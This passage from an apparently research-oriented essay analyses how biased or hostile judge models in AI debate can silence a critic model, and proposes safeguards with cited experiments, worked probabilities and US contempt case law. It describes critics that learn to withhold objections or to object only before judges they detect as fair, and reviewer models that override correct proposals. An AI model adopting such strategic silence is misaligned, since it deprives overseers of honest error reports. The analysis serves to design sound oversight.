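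If the critic later apologises and drops its point about zero, the judge can still see the objection. The evidence for this design is indirect. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, so protecting the first critique may preserve most of that benefit. Seeing its own earlier words may also help the critic hold its position, as it did for three of Ni and Zou's four models.

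The saved critique may contain mistakes, so the critic needs a way to withdraw a point and explain why. The design does little to protect the critic in later turns, which matter more when it has to reveal its evidence gradually. It also fails if the critic's instructions or training already lead it to expect hostility and so write a weak first critique.

Another model could act as a moderator and pass on the judge's questions without their tone. If the judge writes "Only a pedant would bring up zero. Why does it matter?", the moderator would send the critic "Why does zero matter?" It would also have to delete threats rather than rephrase them, because a threat can be polite, as in "Further objections will count against you." Alternatively, the judge could choose from a short, fixed list of messages, such as "Which step do you dispute?" or "Give a value for which the answer fails". This avoids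 the risk of a bad paraphrase, but the judge could not express a confusion that the designers had not foreseen.

Both versions are proposals, and neither stops a judge from showing a preference through civil questions. For example, a judge could challenge the critic after every turn and never challenge the proposer. Giving the judge the same number of questions for each side would make this harder.

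### Hiding identities and swapping sides

Hiding the debaters' names prevents a judge from favouring one by name, as the partisan judge did in *The Hunger Game Debate*. Hiding their roles is harder, because a text that attacks an answer is obviously the critic's. Hiding roles works best when the dispute can be reduced to two opposing claims, but many criticisms cannot be put in that form.

Where the roles are interchangeable, the judge can rule twice on the same speeches, with the labels or the speaking order swapped, and the debaters receive the average of the two rulings. Researchers already use such swaps to detect bias. Averaging only partly protects the critic's incentives, as the invented example of a judge with a log-odds bias of 2 shows. In that example, the bias follows the label "critic", so it hurts a speech under one labelling and helps it under the other.

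| Ruling | Speech wins if the error is real | Speech wins if it is not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair judge | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Biased judge, speech labelled "critic" | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Biased judge, speech labelled "proposer" | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Average of the two labellings | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Averaging the two rulings removes the critic's disadvantage, so a critic that points out a real error now wins about two times in three. This matters when failed objections are penalized. If the penalty equals the reward for winning, the critic needs a better than even chance of winning to gain from objecting. The biased judge denied it that chance, and averaging restores it. But the gap in win rates between real and groundless objections stays at 0.32, because a judge that decides partly by label still pays less attention to the content. Swapping labels also doesn't help with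 a judge that dislikes objections under any label. The method requires a second ruling on each debate, but not a second debate.

### Panels of judges

A panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias on the verdict. If each judge is hostile to the critic in 10% of debates, independently of the others, a majority of a three-judge panel is hostile in 2.8% of debates and a majority of a five-judge panel in 0.9%. If the hostility comes from a model or instructions that all the judges share, the rate stays close to 10% however large the panel is.

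However, a panel can expose the critic to more hostile remarks. If all five judges may comment, the chance that the critic reads at least one rises from 10% to 41%. A panel should therefore vote without commenting, or send its questions through a single moderator.

How the judges interact also matters. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for several models to decide which of two answers is better. In the debate version, which ran for three rounds, a judge gave a verdict, a second model criticised it, and the judge kept or changed it. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree. In the other version, two to four models judged independently, and a "meta-judge" either picked one of their judgements or wrote its own after reading them.

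The team changed things that should not affect a verdict, such as the order of the answers, the length of one of them, or a claim that most people prefer one. It then measured how often the verdict stayed the same:

consistency rate = cases with the same verdict before and after the change / all cases

In the debate version, the consistency rate fell by about 8 percentage points after the first exchange and did not recover in later rounds. DeepSeek-V3, for example, kept the same verdict when the answers swapped places in 82% of cases when judging alone, but in only 72% after one exchange. Meta-judges were only about 1.4 points less consistent than a single judge. This loss was clear when they read two judgements, but not statistically significant when they read three or four.

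Ma, Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop as amplified bias. Part of it could be ordinary instability, because a critic that keeps disagreeing gives the judge more chances to change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the answers' order or length. To separate the two, researchers could run each case twice unaltered and measure how often the verdict changes.

The team also added a model modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. As the critic, this model made GPT-4o mini's verdicts more consistent than they were without a debate. As one of several judges, it barely helped, and meta-judges picked its judgements less often than chance. A fair judge on a hostile panel might similarly be ignored if another model decides whose judgement to trust, whereas a vote gives its judgement equal weight. These experiments did not test hostility, so they support independent first judgements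 and a panel of at least three only by analogy.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) divides the work between advocates, a judge and a jury. Advocates defend two competing answers, the judge scores the arguments, and jurors then read the transcript and vote independently. The judge's scores only break ties. The table shows how often the verdict matched human preferences on a benchmark of conversational questions, and how often it stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

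| Jury | Matches human preference | Same verdict after swap |
|---|---|---|
| One juror | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

The personas were roles such as a retired ethics professor or a business owner. All the jurors ran on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, so the panel would keep any prejudice that model has against critics. Five identical jurors can only average out random variation, so their gain of almost nine points is surprisingly large. The single juror's 72.5% is also the score Harrasse and colleagues report for one judge deciding without a debate, so part of the gain may come from holding a debate. With Llama 3 70B in every role, the full system improved on a single judge by only 5.6 points in a test of 100 questions.

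D3 gives the final decision to jurors instead of the judge that comments on the arguments, but a hostile judge could still influence their vote. In the multi-round version, the advocates read the judge's feedback before they write again, and the jurors see that feedback and the scores. Removing both from the jurors' copy would protect the vote. In the one-round version, three advocates per answer write before the judge gives any feedback, which protects the advocates too. This version matched human preferences 85.1% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the multi-round version. Removing the judge's feedback may therefore lower agreement only slightly, but the extra advocates could have made up for some of the loss.

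Harrasse and colleagues also give a proof that several advocates per side separate good answers from bad ones better than one does. The proof assumes that the better answer gains at least as much from extra attempts as the worse one, which can be false. Suppose the better answer's defence always scores 1, the maximum, while the worse answer's is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. With one attempt each, the average gap is 0.50. If each side keeps the best of three attempts, the worse answer averages 0.75 and the gap shrinks to 0.25. Similarly, a critic's objection such as "Zero also solves the equation" is already about as convincing as an objection can be, so extra attempts would mainly help the proposer find a persuasive way to dismiss it.

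The one-round version used about 3.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a single judge, and the version with several rounds used about 5.5 times as many. Anyone already running a debate would need more tokens only for the extra jurors.

### Requiring evidence before a judge can act

A protocol can also limit a judge's power. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested such a limit on a task where one model proposed a decision and a reviewer could recommend another. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under an "evidence gate", the reviewer had to supply a record showing that the proposal broke a stated rule and that the replacement complied, and the recommendation took effect only if a program confirmed the record against the data.

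In the main tasks, the models chose one of seven policies for a group of seven simulated people. The policy had to stay within a set distance of what one protected person wanted. Among the policies within that limit, the best was the one closest overall to what everybody wanted. A proposal could therefore be the best policy, break the limit, or comply without being the best. Other tasks concerned public projects with limits on cost and coverage. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in results came from the reviewer's authority, not its advice. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the gate produced the best final decision.

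| Task | Reviewer | Proposal was correct | Proposal broke the rule | Proposal complied but was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies | Mistral Small 24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Projects | Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects | Mistral Small 24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

With broad authority, each model spoiled 85 of the 96 correct policy proposals. By design, the gate spoiled none, because a correct proposal breaks no rule. For the same reason, it blocked every improvement to proposals that followed the rules but were not the best. Blocking these improvements lost 87.5 points when Mistral reviewed public projects, a task on which its advice was often good.

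Whether the gate is worth having depends on how often the original decision is right. If no proposals break the rule, the gate's gains on Mistral's project reviews outweigh its losses when more than about 68% of proposals are correct (87.5 / (87.5 + 40.6)). For the same model's policy reviews, the threshold is about 7%.

Giving the reviewer more options was a less dependable safeguard. In a follow-up, Ali let the reviewer explicitly keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the case. Qwen made none of 48 correct proposals worse, but it left 19 of 48 rule-breaking ones in place. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model ever escalated. A debate judge may likewise impose a sanction even when it has the option not to.

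The experiment had no debaters or penalties, so applying the gate to sanctions on debaters is an inference. To sanction a debater, the judge would have to name the rule and quote the offending words, and a program would check both. If the judge accused the critic of misquoting the proposer, the program would search the transcript for the quotation. If the judge wanted to penalise the critic for being pedantic about zero, it would have no rule to cite, so the sanction would fail. A critic that breaks no rule would be as safe as a correct proposal, but misconduct that no program can verify would go unpunished.

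Ali used two small models and tasks in which a program could identify the best option. He warns that an incomplete rule can make the gate protect the wrong goal very reliably. A gate on verdicts would be harder to build than one on sanctions, because people use debate mainly for questions that no program can settle.

### Letting a different judge decide sanctions

Some misconduct takes judgement to assess, and courts have long had to decide who should assess it when the judge has quarrelled with the lawyer involved. U.S. judges can punish contempt of court, such as disrupting a trial, sometimes without a separate trial. In *Offutt v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a judge who had argued with a defence lawyer throughout a 14-day criminal trial and threatened to have a marshal gag the lawyer if he said another word. When the trial ended, the judge sentenced the lawyer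 to ten days in custody for contempt.

An appeals court agreed that the lawyer had misbehaved but cut his sentence to 48 hours. It also overturned his client's conviction because of the judge's conduct. Under its authority to supervise the federal courts, the Supreme Court set aside the contempt conviction and ordered a new hearing before a different judge. It reasoned that judges may "quite unwittingly identify offense to self with obstruction to law." The lawyer did not have to be innocent to get a new judge, who could still have punished him.

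The rule also applies when the judge did not start the quarrel. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mayberry v. Pennsylvania* (1971), a prisoner defending himself had repeatedly insulted the judge during a 21-day trial. The judge waited until the end of the trial to sentence him to 11 to 22 years for contempt. The Court held that the prisoner had a constitutional due process right to have another judge try the contempt charges. But it added that a judge "cannot be driven out of a case" and that this judge could have acted immediately. The U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Criminal Resource Manual 782* that even a biased judge may punish contempt at once to keep order, but must hand the matter to another judge if the punishment waits until the end of the trial. Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now bars a judge from presiding over a contempt trial about disrespect or criticism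 directed at that judge, unless the defendant consents.

A debate protocol could copy this division. A program would immediately stop a debater who floods the transcript with text. For anything less urgent, the judge would file a complaint that the debaters cannot see, and the debate would continue to a verdict. A different judge would then read the rule, the disputed passage and the critic's defence, but not the first judge's remarks. The U.S. Supreme Court required a similar chance to respond in *Taylor v. Hayes* (1974), holding that a lawyer facing contempt charges needs notice and an opportunity to be heard.

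This design is only a proposal for AI debate. A new copy of the same model has not read the quarrel, so the quarrel cannot affect its decision, but unlike a new person, it has the same built-in biases as the judge it replaces. A different model would be safer. Replacing the judge adds little overhead if complaints are rare.

An appeal could also make the critic less afraid to object. In *Sacher v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court argued that contempt sentences need not intimidate lawyers, because lawyers can appeal on both law and fact. In the invented example of a critic's incentives, an objection to a real error succeeds only 35% of the time before the judge with a bias of 2, so a sanction of 1 for each failed objection silences the critic. If an appeal cancels 80% of the sanctions imposed for reporting real errors, the expected sanction for a failed report falls to 0.2. Reporting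 a real error is then worth 0.35 − 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.22, and silence is worth 0, so the critic should speak. This works only if the appeal judge can recognise real errors and the critic knows, from experience or its instructions, that appeals succeed.

Replacing the judge after every harsh remark would go too far. In *Liteky et al. v. United States* (1994), defendants argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that a judge should have stepped down because he had shown impatience and animosity towards the defence in an earlier trial and had admonished a lawyer and defendants in the later one. The Court disagreed. According to the official summary of its decision, a judge's rulings alone almost never justify removal. Ordinary admonishments and opinions formed during a case do not justify it either, unless they reveal favouritism or antagonism so deep that fair judgement would be impossible.

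The legal reasoning partly applies to AI debate. A judge that calls an objection weak may be right, and if complaints could remove judges, debaters would have a reason to complain about any judge they expected to rule against them. But the test in *Liteky* is whether the judge can still decide fairly. An AI debate also depends on the critic continuing to object, and a remark that passes the test could still silence the critic. Courts have to infer bias from a judge's conduct because they cannot hold the same trial twice, whereas developers can rerun a verdict with the sides swapped and measure the bias directly. They could also have a new judge decide every verdict, so that neither debater gains anything by provoking the original judge.

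### Training the critic to keep objecting

Changing the judge between training debates would make it harder for a critic to learn one judge's dislikes. Suppose three quarters of the debates have a fair judge, for whom finding a real error is worth 0.60 more than making a groundless complaint, and the rest have a judge with a log-odds bias of 4, for whom it is worth only 0.06 more. The average advantage is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.06, or about 0.47, so the critic keeps most of its incentive to find real errors. This benefit comes from including fair judges rather than from variety itself. If half the judges leaned towards the critic by 2 and half against it by 2, the advantage would be left at 0.32, as it is when averaging swapped labels.

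If the critic can tell which judge it faces, it can learn to object only when the judge is fair. The protocol should therefore hide the judge's identity and views from the critic. Using several models and sets of instructions for the judges takes some extra work, and testing each judge for bias beforehand adds to it. The protocol also fails if the models share a weakness.

Developers could also train the critic to withstand hostile remarks. They would plant errors in the answers being debated, insert scripted insults from the judge into some of the debates, and reward the critic for reporting the errors regardless of what the judge says. In some debates, the judge should correctly explain why the critic's objection is wrong. Otherwise the critic might learn to ignore everything the judge writes.

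A biased judge rejects many correct objections, so training should penalise only breaches that a program can check, such as altered quotations or excess length. Google DeepMind has tested one such rule, a word limit. This restriction does not deter groundless complaints unless they also lose the critic the debate. When developers know the right answer, they can penalise false accusations directly, without relying on the judge.

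### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | What it blocks | Evidence | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge silent until the verdict | Remarks | Tested for accuracy: no loss for human judges | Misunderstandings go uncorrected |
| First critique saved before the judge speaks | Effect of remarks on the first critique | Indirect: one critique gave most of the benefit of debate | Later turns remain exposed |
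| Moderated or fixed-form questions | Insults and threats in remarks | Proposed | Lost detail; one-sided questions remain |
| Hidden names and swapped sides | Verdict bias tied to names, labels or order | Swaps tested for detecting bias; protection inferred | A second ruling; the incentive to be accurate stays weak |
| Panel that votes independently | One judge's verdict bias | Tested on ordinary biases by Ma, Zhang and colleagues and Harrasse and colleagues | Several rulings; shared bias remains |
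| Evidence gate on sanctions | Sanctions without proof | Tested by Ali on a review task; use in debate inferred | Uncheckable misconduct goes unpunished |
| Different judge for sanctions | Sanctions that grow out of a quarrel | Legal precedent; proposed for AI debate | An extra judge for each complaint |
| Varied judges in training | Habits learned from one judge | Proposed | Several judges to test; shared bias remains |
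| Penalties only for checkable breaches | Sanctions that deter correct objections | Word limit tested in training | Groundless complaints need another deterrent |

Developers could start by saving the first critique and keeping the judge silent, because neither requires extra model calls. If the judge often misunderstands the critic, they could allow moderated questions and still save the first critique. These measures don't correct an unfair verdict. When verdicts are also used to train the critic, developers would need fair judges as well, and would have to check them for bias before training starts, because a critic that learns to stay silent under one judge can remain silent after that judge is replaced.
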